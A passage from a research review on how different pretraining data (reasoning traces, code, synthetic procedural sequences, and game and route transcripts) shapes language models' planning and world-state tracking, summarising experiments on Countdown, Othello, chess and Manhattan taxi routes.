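Lee and colleagues also found that the pattern of influence across formats carried over from one training run to another, but the scores for individual passages did not. If this holds for larger models, the difference Ruis and colleagues found between kinds of document is more trustworthy than the rank of any one page, such as the order-of-operations sheet.

### Text that shows someone checking and starting again

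A slope has a standard method, but many problems don't, and a solver has to search for one. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four behaviours that help with this. Their main test was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, using each number once, a solver might write:

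- **Backward chaining:** "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8 to go with the 4."
- **Subgoal setting:** "First I'll make 8 from 25, 30 and 3."
- **Backtracking:** "25 + 3 is 28, and 30 − 28 is only 2. I'll try something else."
- **Verification:** "30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32, so this works."

Backward chaining and subgoal setting are forms of planning, because the outcome determines the steps. However, this planning appears in written text, and the study didn't look for latent planning inside the models.

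Two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both began with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%. From around step 30, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as it verified and backtracked more often. Llama did little of either throughout. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen had displayed all four behaviours more often than Llama.

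That comparison alone doesn't show that the behaviours caused the improvement, since the two models differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, with instructions to display particular behaviours. The results depended on what the solutions contained:

- With solutions that displayed the behaviours, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance.
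- With empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of the same length as real reasoning, it stayed at around 30–35%.
- With solutions that displayed the behaviours but reached the wrong answer, it did as well as with correct solutions.

The placeholder control rules out the explanation that Llama only needed to learn to write longer answers. The wrong-answer control shows that the example solutions did not need to reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers afterwards, so the examples only had to show the model how to search. A solution can miss the target even if every sum in it is right, so the wrong-answer control doesn't show that false facts are harmless.

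When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, and backward chaining and subgoal setting less frequent. On this game, training favoured trial and error over the behaviours that most resemble planning. Every set of behavioural examples included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether subgoal setting or backward chaining would have helped without it.

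The last experiment is the most relevant to pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues examined a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent, probably because people publish the solution that worked and leave out their failed attempts. The researchers then selected documents that displayed the four behaviours and others that barely did. A larger Qwen model rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen after training on the set rich in the four behaviours, but improved little after training on the other set.

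The comparison is well designed because the two sets match in size, format and broad subject. Its main weakness is that the rewriting instructions explicitly called for the behaviours in the enriched set but not in the control, so the effect may come partly from thoughts the rewriting model added rather than from the original pages. The amount of text was small, about one part in 700,000 of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, but Llama received it at the end, when it might have had an outsized effect. The result also comes from one small model and one game.

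### What reinforcement learning can build on

Gandhi and colleagues explain the difference between Llama and Qwen by noting that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts. If a model never succeeds, every attempt earns the same reward, so training doesn't reinforce one over another. Pretraining therefore has to supply what the model needs for its first successes.

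Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using 100-million-parameter models whose entire training they controlled. The models learned from 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. The researchers could set the number of arithmetic operations in each problem, and they checked every step of a solution, not just the answer.

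They measured pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@128 is 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸, so a problem a model solves only 1% of the time has a pass@128 of 72%. Reinforcement learning that only makes a model more reliable can raise its first-attempt score and leave pass@128 nearly unchanged.

That result is for problems of up to 10 operations, the range that pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, had a larger effect. It raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. When the reinforcement learning itself used problems of 17 to 20 operations, the model made little progress because it had almost no successes to learn from.

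In another experiment, pretraining included zoo problems of every length but only the shortest school problems, which had two operations. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of these school problems and then applied reinforcement learning to both subjects. Models pretrained with a share of 0% or 0.1% failed to learn longer school problems, while those with 1% learned to solve school problems of up to 20 operations.

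The threshold can be lower than 1%. When the school problems in pretraining covered all lengths, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even if reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. A few complete examples may therefore be as effective as many simple ones.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separated the skills from their combination more strictly. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 47192 gives 71924 and then 01924. Each test problem used both operations in a sequence of two to four steps. Qu trained three small models on different selections of examples and then gave them the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model then solved a test problem in one attempt.

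| Examples before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F alone, then 300 combinations | 17% | 23% | 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combinations | 45% | 98% | 31% |
| F and G separately, then 300 combinations | 99% | 99% | 87% |

The models that had learned F and G separately performed each one almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning, none of them solved a single test problem in 9,600 attempts. Small errors alone don't explain this, since even 99% accuracy per operation would give 96% on a sequence of four. After reinforcement learning, two of the three models still solved none. The exception was Gemma, which had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems used for reinforcement learning at least once in 64 attempts, apparently enough for learning to start.

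Separate mastery isn't necessary either. The models that saw G only within combinations almost always failed when asked to perform G by itself, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning made those solutions more common. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish whether testing each skill separately predicts anything beyond what complete solutions already show.

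The results are consistent if a model has to learn how to combine steps from some part of its training. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the zoo problems taught long sequences, so short school problems were enough to extend that ability to a new subject. Qu's models had no other source of mixed sequences. A corpus that describes many single steps could therefore leave a model unable to link them, even after reinforcement learning. Both studies used small models and artificial tasks that specify the quantities or operations involved. Ordinary planning is harder because the planner also has to decide which actions to consider.

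### Are factual records inert?

The school problems can also be read as evidence for the value of facts. They often leave relations unstated, such as that a city's total number of schools is the sum of its elementary, high and medical schools. Solving them requires this knowledge as well as the ability to follow a long calculation. The short school problems may have supplied both the knowledge and the vocabulary, and when they were nearly absent, skill with zoo problems was not enough.

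*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compares the two kinds of knowledge more directly, although it adds them to a model's input rather than its training data. The facts were definitions, formulas and theorems, and the procedures were ways to break up a problem, solution plans and advice on checking. Both helped, and procedures generally helped more. Facts did relatively well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, probably because a definition is sometimes enough to answer a question.

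So factual records probably have some effect too. Maya's plan makes sense only because coats have pockets, keys fit into them and sofas have gaps between the cushions. Someone who knew how to search a house systematically but knew none of this might start where the keys are unlikely to be. Records can supply what a planner needs to know about the options and their likely results, while procedures and visible problem-solving show how to turn that knowledge into steps.

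The evidence for this division of labour is incomplete, because none of these studies removed factual records from a corpus and then tested planning. Doing so might well have only a small effect. In the experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the sentences that stated particular facts did little harm, so a model might likewise learn much of what it needs for planning from the remaining stories, manuals and conversations.

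## What do code and algorithmically generated sequences contribute?

Ruis and colleagues found that some of the passages that most influenced how a model calculated slopes were short programs. Code is the strictest kind of procedure, because a program won't run unless the programmer specifies exactly what each step acts on. A recipe, by contrast, can leave the cook to work out what "the mixture" contains by step five.

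Researchers have studied the effect of code by adding it to a model's training data or removing it. They have also trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as strings of brackets, which have some of the structure of code but no subject matter.

### A program and a story about the same events

This program keeps a record of where two objects are:

```
where = {}

def move(item, place):
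    where[item] = place

move("keys", "coat")
move("phone", "table")
move("keys", "drawer")
if where["phone"] == "table":
    move("phone", where["keys"])
```

The same events could happen in a story. Maya leaves her keys in her coat and her phone on the table. Tom moves the keys to the drawer, sees the phone still on the table, and puts it in the drawer too.

| Event | Keys | Phone |
|---|---|---|
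| Maya leaves her keys in her coat | coat | not yet known |
| Maya leaves her phone on the table | coat | table |
| Tom moves the keys | drawer | table |
| Tom puts the phone with them | drawer | drawer |

The phone ends up in the drawer, although neither version states this. A reader of the story has to work out that "them" means the keys and remember that the keys have moved. The program is more explicit. The variable `where` holds the current state, and `move` is a subroutine, a set of instructions that a programmer writes once and reuses. The line beginning with `if` is a condition, so the last move happens only if the phone is on the table. The order also matters, because the phone would end up in the coat if the last two lines came before Tom moved the keys.

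However, the source code doesn't contain the values in the table's two right-hand columns, which exist only while the program runs. A model that learns from source code has to infer them, and doing so improves its predictions only where later text depends on them.

The program also leaves out what Maya believes and why Tom was tidying up. Maya didn't see Tom move the keys, so she still believes they are in her coat. Representing that would require a second record for her beliefs, which few ordinary programs need. So code should help most with the world state, perhaps somewhat with plans, and least with what other agents believe and want.

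### Tracking objects after extra training on code

Entity tracking is the ability to follow how the things described in a text change. In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 could do this to some extent, while GPT-3 seemed unable to. They suspected that GPT-3.5 had learned it from code, but couldn't check because too little about the training data was public. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared open models with versions given extra training on code.

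The models read what was in each of seven boxes, then up to 12 changes such as "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2", and had to list what each box now contained. The researchers grouped the results by how many changes had affected a box, because a model can get an untouched box right by copying the opening description. The original Llama 7B was right for 98% of untouched boxes and 4% of the others.

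| Base model | Effect of the extra code |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B and 70B | Consistently better on boxes that had changed |
| DeepSeek, 7B | Consistently better on boxes that had changed |
| Gemma, 8B | Small gains on boxes with one or two changes |
| Llama 2, 7B | Small gains, mostly on boxes with no changes or one |

On boxes whose contents had changed, neither version of Llama 2 7B did better than random guessing among the objects the text had mentioned with the box. Kim and colleagues suggest that both model size and the amount of code matter. The DeepSeek model, about as large as Llama 2 7B, received 2 trillion tokens of extra training on code, while the Llama models received 500 billion.

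The comparison has an important weakness because the code models also had more training overall, and the researchers had no models trained on the same amount of extra prose. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, which is some evidence that code in particular helped, but some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets.

These early results come from old models. According to its title, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds the ability in much smaller models, using naturalistic stories. So Llama 2 7B's failure on the boxes doesn't mean models of its size are generally unable to track entities.

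The evidence is also all behavioural. Kim and colleagues didn't look inside their models, so they can't tell whether the extra code improved a world-state representation or only how the models used it. Before *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), mechanistic studies of full-size models had covered only facts that stay the same, and researchers had examined changing states only in toy models.

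### Plansformer and the blocks

*Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model that has learned from code can more easily learn to plan. It used problems written in a notation that lists the goal, the initial state and the available actions, with each action's requirements and effects. In one set, Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time.

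In one example, block 4 sits on block 2, which sits on block 3, and block 1 is on the table. The goal is a single stack with 4 at the top, then 1, 2 and 3. The correct plan puts block 4 on the table first, even though it belongs at the top, because block 1 has to go underneath it.

In an initial test, the researchers fine-tuned two models on the same Blocksworld problems with the same settings. CodeT5, which had learned from eight programming languages, produced valid plans for 90% of problems, compared with 32% for T5, which had learned from natural language. Without fine-tuning, both models solved fewer than 1% of problems across the four sets in the study. Training on code seems to have made the solutions easier for CodeT5 to learn, though it hadn't taught the model to solve these problems.

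The two models differ in more than their data, though. CodeT5 was also trained on special tasks, such as recognising the names programmers give to things. The planning notation looks a lot like code, and Pallagani and colleagues attribute the gap to CodeT5's familiarity with this kind of input. Fine-tuning both models on the same problems in plain English would show how much of the gap comes from the notation.

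The fine-tuned CodeT5 did more than memorize answers. After training only on problems with two or three blocks, it solved 64% of problems with four or five. But a model fine-tuned on Blocksworld couldn't solve the other kinds of problem, such as delivering packages by truck, without further training on them.

### Removing code while keeping the amount of training fixed

Newer studies train models from scratch on different mixtures, which avoids most of these problems. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and trained models with and without its code. They replaced the removed code with more of the other data, so both models trained on the same number of tokens.

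They counted only standalone programs without comments or explanations as code, so documents that mix code with explanatory text stayed in both versions of the corpus.

Removing code made the models much worse at programming but better at difficult mathematics. Overall, including code lowered performance on mathematical tests by about 14%, with little effect on simple word problems. This conflicts with earlier work by Aryabumi and colleagues, who found the best overall results with about 25% code. Zhao and colleagues think that earlier studies counted mixed documents as code and that these documents, rather than the bare programs, improved reasoning.

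That explanation is plausible, but this comparison can't confirm it, because both models learned from the mixed documents. The model without standalone code also trained on more mathematics, which could account for its better scores. The result shows that standalone code was less useful for mathematics than the data that replaced it, but it doesn't show that code harms reasoning.

Another experiment gives this explanation some indirect support. The researchers kept the total amount of mathematics fixed but increased the share of highly structured examples that support multi-step reasoning. Results on difficult mathematics improved substantially, while programming results fell by only about 1%.

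*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. Billion-parameter models trained on more code did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday physical knowledge (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77). The paper suggests this is because code doesn't describe how people and objects interact in the physical world. More code might therefore make a model better at tracking where an object is but leave it knowing less about what can happen to that object.

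More code also went with slightly better results on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, where code seems unlikely to help. But the correlation was only 0.51, which could easily arise by chance with nine mixtures.

These two studies are the best-controlled experiments on code, but neither tested entity tracking, the ability that code seems most likely to improve. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) comes closer, since its main test is state tracking, in which a model is given a starting state and a sequence of relations and has to infer the final state. The best mixture depended on how complex the reasoning was and how much of the problem space the data covered, so there may be no single best proportion of code either.

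*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) altered code in fine-tuning data by removing whitespace, shuffling comments or having a model rewrite programs as pseudocode and flowcharts. A researcher could pretrain models on such variants and then give them the boxes task, which would help separate the effect of the computation from the effect of the layout.

### Training on brackets before words

Generated sequences separate structure from subject matter more completely. Researchers usually use them for pre-pretraining, a short stage before ordinary pretraining:

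1. They start with random parameters and train the model on sequences that a simple algorithm produces.
2. They keep most of the parameters, but often reset the ones tied to the vocabulary, since brackets and English words need different tokens.
3. They train the model on ordinary text and compare it with a model that skipped the first stage.

The sequences vary in what they require of the model:

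| Data | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | ( [ { } ] ) | Remember which brackets are open, and in what order |
| Set | 1 2 2 becomes 1 2 | Notice and drop repeated items |
| Stack | Add 1, add 2, add 3, remove one: 2 1 is left | Keep a list from which the newest item always comes off first |
| Cellular automaton | A grid of cells, step after step | Predict how each cell will change |

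*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) first tested tiny transformers on looking up one item in a list of 30 pairs. Models that had already been trained on nested brackets reached 98% accuracy, compared with about 10% for models without this extra stage. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the pretraining sequences, so it came from the structure of the sequences.

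They then ran tests with ordinary corpora. About 2 million tokens of generated data, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the total, clearly improved learning on web text, code and mathematics. Alternatively, a model that began with generated data could reach the same loss with only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. Larger models of up to 1.3 billion parameters also benefited.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a richer source, automata on 12 by 12 grids in which each cell has one of ten values. At every step, a small neural network sets each cell's next value from the current values of the cell and its neighbours. Every sequence has its own randomly chosen network, so the language model has to infer each new rule from the earlier steps instead of memorising a single rule.

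The researchers trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. These models typically ended with 4 to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to the exponential of the average loss, than ordinary models, and reached the ordinary models' final performance up to 1.6 times faster. Starting with the automata data also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, almost ten times as much data.

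Reasoning improved less consistently. On school mathematics problems, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the success rate within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

### Which layers carry the benefit

Researchers test where a model stores what it learned from generated data by keeping the trained parameters in some components and resetting the others before the next training stage. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with two-layer transformers in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. One model, which had learned to repeat its input, later reached 18.8% accuracy on the look-up task when they kept all of its parameters. It reached 99.0% when they kept only the attention layers, apparently because what the rest of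 the model had learned interfered with the task.

They also combined the attention layers of a model trained on the Set task with the feed-forward networks of a model trained on a cellular automaton. Feed-forward networks process each position separately. The table shows accuracy after further training on each task, along with the baseline Jiang and colleagues give for the same experiment.

| Starting parameters | Look-up | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
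|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Attention from Set | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Whole model from the automaton | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Attention from Set, feed-forward from the automaton | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

The combined model did well on all four tasks, so different components can hold separately useful skills. Shuffling the trained parameters within each layer removed most of the benefit for look-up and addition but less for sorting. Some of the improvement in sorting may therefore come from starting with parameter values of a suitable size rather than from a learned skill.

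Results for larger models differ on which layers provide the benefit. In the cellular automata study, most of the benefit for both web text and code came from the attention layers, and keeping the trained feed-forward networks made learning from web text slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers mattered most for code without comments, feed-forward networks mattered more for natural language, and keeping both worked best for mathematics and commented code. The two studies used different generated data and models of different sizes, so where the benefit comes from probably depends on what a model learns first.

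Lee and colleagues also found that models trained on automata had 22 times as many heads that match patterns as induction heads do, compared with models with random parameters. An untrained model is an easy comparison, since training on ordinary text also produces induction heads. But the result suggests that these models start faster partly because they learned to look for repeated patterns before seeing any text.

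### Formal derivations

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used logical proofs, which are closer to problem-solving than brackets are. For example, suppose Maya drives if her keys are in the coat and walks if they are in the drawer. If the keys must be in one or the other, then she drives or walks. The researchers generated each proof by starting from its conclusion and working backwards through a library of 247 logical rules. A model then had to predict the next step from the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, which was labelled as the goal.

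They trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of proofs, then on roughly 100 billion tokens of web text. It reached 80% average accuracy on 17 language tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than a model without the first stage. At the end of training, the averages were:

| First stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logical proofs | 87.4% |
| Brackets | 80.3% |
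| None | 77.3% |
| Simple algorithms, including Set | 76.8% |

The researchers trained each model on the full 100 billion tokens just once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first stage reached 80%, which puts the model without a first stage at a disadvantage.

The model trained on proofs differed most from the ordinary model in the middle layers, roughly layers 4 to 9 of 14. Cheng and colleagues did not reset individual layers to see how the skills changed, so their results don't show which layers are responsible for the benefit.

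### Do the gains last?

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested whether a head start fades as a model reads more text. They trained models of 135 and 360 million parameters first on the stack task, which made up about 1% of the tokens, and then on web text, about 2.7 billion tokens for the smaller model. They then fine-tuned the models on questions that require several facts.

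On MuSiQue, one of three sets of such questions, the smaller model's F1 score rose by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. The advantage appeared at every point in pretraining that the researchers checked. The model was no better than an ordinary one at predicting text, so comparing only loss would have missed the benefit.

The gains came on questions where each step depends on the previous answer, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Questions that compare two separate facts showed no consistent gain. The steps of a plan also depend on earlier steps, although a question, unlike a goal, largely determines which steps to take.

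Practice at tracking just any kind of state is not enough to explain why the stack helps. As a control, Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, from which the oldest item comes off first. After "add A, add B, remove one, add C", a stack holds A and C, while a queue holds B and C. Both require the model to keep track of a changing list, yet models that began with the queue did worse on the questions than models with no first stage at all. The researchers don't explain why the stack works better.

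The stack data helped most when the researchers put it at the very start, less when they inserted it partway through the web text, and on average not at all when they added it afterwards. The Olmo team's lower-compute ablations, which add data late in training, could therefore miss a benefit like this one.

A few billion tokens is very little by current standards. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters with up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary data. For the synthetic first stage of training, they mostly used sequences of brackets of several types that can overlap. In nine of 12 combinations of model size and data mixture, the average score on a range of tests rose by at least 0.6 points. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens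 of later training. An equally long first stage on ordinary text had almost no effect, so the extra training steps alone don't explain the gains.

The main exception was the Olmo 3 mixture, where the brackets made no difference at 3 billion parameters and slightly lowered the scores at 1 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that tasks led to better results only if they improved a model's ability to retrieve earlier parts of a long text. Models with better results did not reliably have better grammar.

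So some gains last for at least 100 billion tokens, but not with every kind of generated data. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the model that began with simple algorithms was in the end no better than the one with no first stage. Nobody has shown whether any of these gains would last through the trillions of tokens that developers now use.

### From tracking states to having goals

This evidence bears most directly on tracking the state of the world, which the boxes and stack tasks test. It also covers general skills such as retrieval and following a chain of steps. A planner needs both, but the studies mostly measure what models write or how well they predict, and rarely look inside the model for a representation of a situation or a plan.

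The evidence on planning is weaker. Plansformer generated valid plans, but Pallagani and colleagues didn't test whether it chose later moves before generating earlier ones. Nainani and colleagues found latent planning in a model writing code, but they didn't vary how much code the model was trained on. None of these studies tested whether code helps a model track another agent's false beliefs.

Two of the datasets, the planning problems and the logical proofs, label a goal explicitly, but only as part of the input. A model that uses the goal should predict the next step better, because the same premises often allow several valid ones. These datasets would be good for studying how models represent goals. Researchers could train a second model on the same proofs without the goal, or replace the model's internal activity for one goal with its activity for another and check whether the next step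 changes. Cheng and colleagues did neither, and their later tests covered language skills such as word formation and reading comprehension.

There is even less evidence about whether code makes a model inclined to act. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) examines small models that readily produce tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something. Tool calls consist largely of brackets, quotation marks and short names, which are very common in code and rare in prose. The paper concludes that code-heavy pretraining made the models generally likely to open such brackets but didn't teach them when a call was appropriate. Source code contains many function calls but, unlike the logs of software agents, seldom records the decision to make one.

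## What do records of games and journeys teach a model?

The transcript of a game consists almost entirely of decisions, which source code seldom records. It doesn't show the position after each move, so a model has to work out the position to predict legal moves reliably. Researchers can check whether the model does this, because a simple program can replay the game and give the true position. They can also compare a model trained on games by players who want to win with one trained on random moves.

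### Random and human games of Othello

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps against another disc of the player's own colour, so one move can change many squares. A transcript lists only the square where each disc was placed, such as "A4".

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained small transformers on lists of Othello moves without giving them the rules or the shape of the board. One model learned from human games and another from games of random legal moves. Probes recovered the board from the random-game model's internal activity. When the researchers edited that internal board, the model chose moves that were legal on the edited version. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023)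 found that a linear probe is enough to recover the board if it labels the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) extended the result to seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, and found that all seven learned similar features of the board.

Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried the same techniques on the model trained on human games, according to Karvonen (2024) in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. That model was also more easily disrupted by unexpected moves. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had both models play out games while replacing some of their moves with random legal ones. Without replacements, both produced only legal games. With 10% of moves replaced,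 97% of the random-game model's games were still legal, compared with 5% for the model trained on human games.

One explanation is that random players reach positions that sensible players avoid, so a model trained on their games has to handle a wider range of positions. But Karvonen points out that there were only 132,921 human games, compared with 16 million random ones. The human-game model may just have had too little data to learn from.

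### Sixteen million human chess games

Karvonen trained two models on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess to find out whether human games can teach a model the state of a board. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. It hadn't memorised whole games, since each of 100 sampled games differed from everything in the training data by the tenth turn.

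A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 74.7% on a network with random parameters, a high baseline, presumably because many squares are empty for much of the game. Karvonen then tested whether the model used this internal board. He found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the model's activations, without changing the transcript. The share of the model's moves that would be legal with the piece gone rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edit also made other pieces less distinct on the internal board.

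So a model can learn the state of a board from games played by people trying to win. This makes dataset size a plausible explanation for the Othello result but doesn't confirm it, because Karvonen changed the game as well as the number of transcripts. A clean test would use equal numbers of random and human games with the same rules.

Human games, unlike random ones, also reflect differences in skill. The transcripts did not include ratings, yet a probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the network's parameters were random. Karvonen calculated a skill vector by subtracting the model's average activity in games by weak players from its average activity in games by strong ones. Adding the vector barely helped in normal games, but subtracting it cut the model's score from 69.6% to 11.9%.

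He then started games with 20 random moves. The model scored only 16.7%, but 43.2% with the skill vector added. It probably predicted more bad moves because random openings look like beginners' play. A skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. These results support Andreas's argument that inferring an author's state helps a model predict text. They also show that the model could play much better than it did by default.

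The random openings are also a kind of detour test, because most of these games must have reached positions that no training game contained. The chess model could still win from many of those positions. The Othello model trained on a much smaller set of human games could rarely keep its moves legal after a few replacements.

### Playing better than the players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* whether a model can outplay everyone whose games it learned from. They trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess chess games, capping player ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but the model with a cap of 1500 did not outplay the players in its training data.

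The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely output. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six mistakes. A model that copies this distribution plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always picks the most common move, which is the best one. Low temperature thus acts as a vote among the players and removes mistakes they don't share. If most players made the same mistake, low temperature would make the model worse.

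Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot. They attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety, because stronger players chose more similar moves in the common positions where variety could be measured. That explanation is tentative because it rests on only three datasets. Model size might also be the limit, since two models with different caps both reached about 1500.

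Records of purposeful play can therefore show the best move more clearly than any single player does, if the players make different mistakes. The experiment doesn't show whether the model represents winning as a goal, because the researchers measured only its moves, not what caused them inside the model.

### Two sets of rules in one model

All of these models learned a single game, while a web corpus describes many situations that follow different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

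The models represented the board in much the same way for both games. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. With scrambled names, the internal codes for the two boards had a similarity of only 0.03. Rotating one code to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes rotated in the same way.

Some sequences of moves are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards. When the other game was the variant that flips only the outermost discs, the model tracked both boards, and a small circuit in the fourth and fifth of its eight layers determined which rules its predictions followed. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Adjusting the circuit could raise this share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

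The variant with disappearing discs gave a different result. Its games quickly become impossible under ordinary rules, and of 20 million random games, only about 19 would still be ambiguous at move ten. On ambiguous sequences, the model largely dropped the variant's board, which probes read with about 67% accuracy, compared with 99% for the ordinary board. So the model kept an alternative representation of the board only where the training data often made it useful. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, so their results don't show what happens to a set of rules that appears in a tiny share of the data.

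### Three ways to cross Manhattan

Othello and chess have no destination, so Vafa and colleagues also studied journeys. They matched taxi pick-up and drop-off points to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Because the taxi data don't record which streets a driver took, the researchers generated the routes in three ways:

- **Shortest paths:** the shortest route for each taxi ride.
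- **Noisy shortest paths:** the shortest route after adding random delays to the streets, as traffic would. They made 50 versions of the map with different delays.
- **Random walks:** a route that starts anywhere and takes a random street at each intersection, ignoring the taxi data.

Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, a list of directions such as N or SW, and then an end marker, but the models never received a map.

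All three models seemed to do well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes followed real streets, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Probes identified the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a map. They give the example of a very tall version of Connect 4, with 1,000 rows, in which players simply fill up seven columns. Choosing a column at random is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full. A model could therefore score highly while recording nothing about the board. They proposed two stricter tests:

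- **Compression:** two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked that the model gave every step a probability above 0.01 after the other route as well.
- **Distinction:** two different situations should allow different continuations, although the difference may appear only after several moves. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from one situation but not the other, and M the set that the model accepts from one but not the other. The model's recall is |B ∩ M| / |B|.

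The table also includes a mild detour test, in which the researchers replaced 1% of a model's moves with random legal ones and counted the routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Parameters | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% |
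| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% |

The random-walk model did far better than the others but still failed half of the compression tests. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street whenever a route could not follow a real one. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at that model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that all three models had incoherent maps.

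### Intersection features

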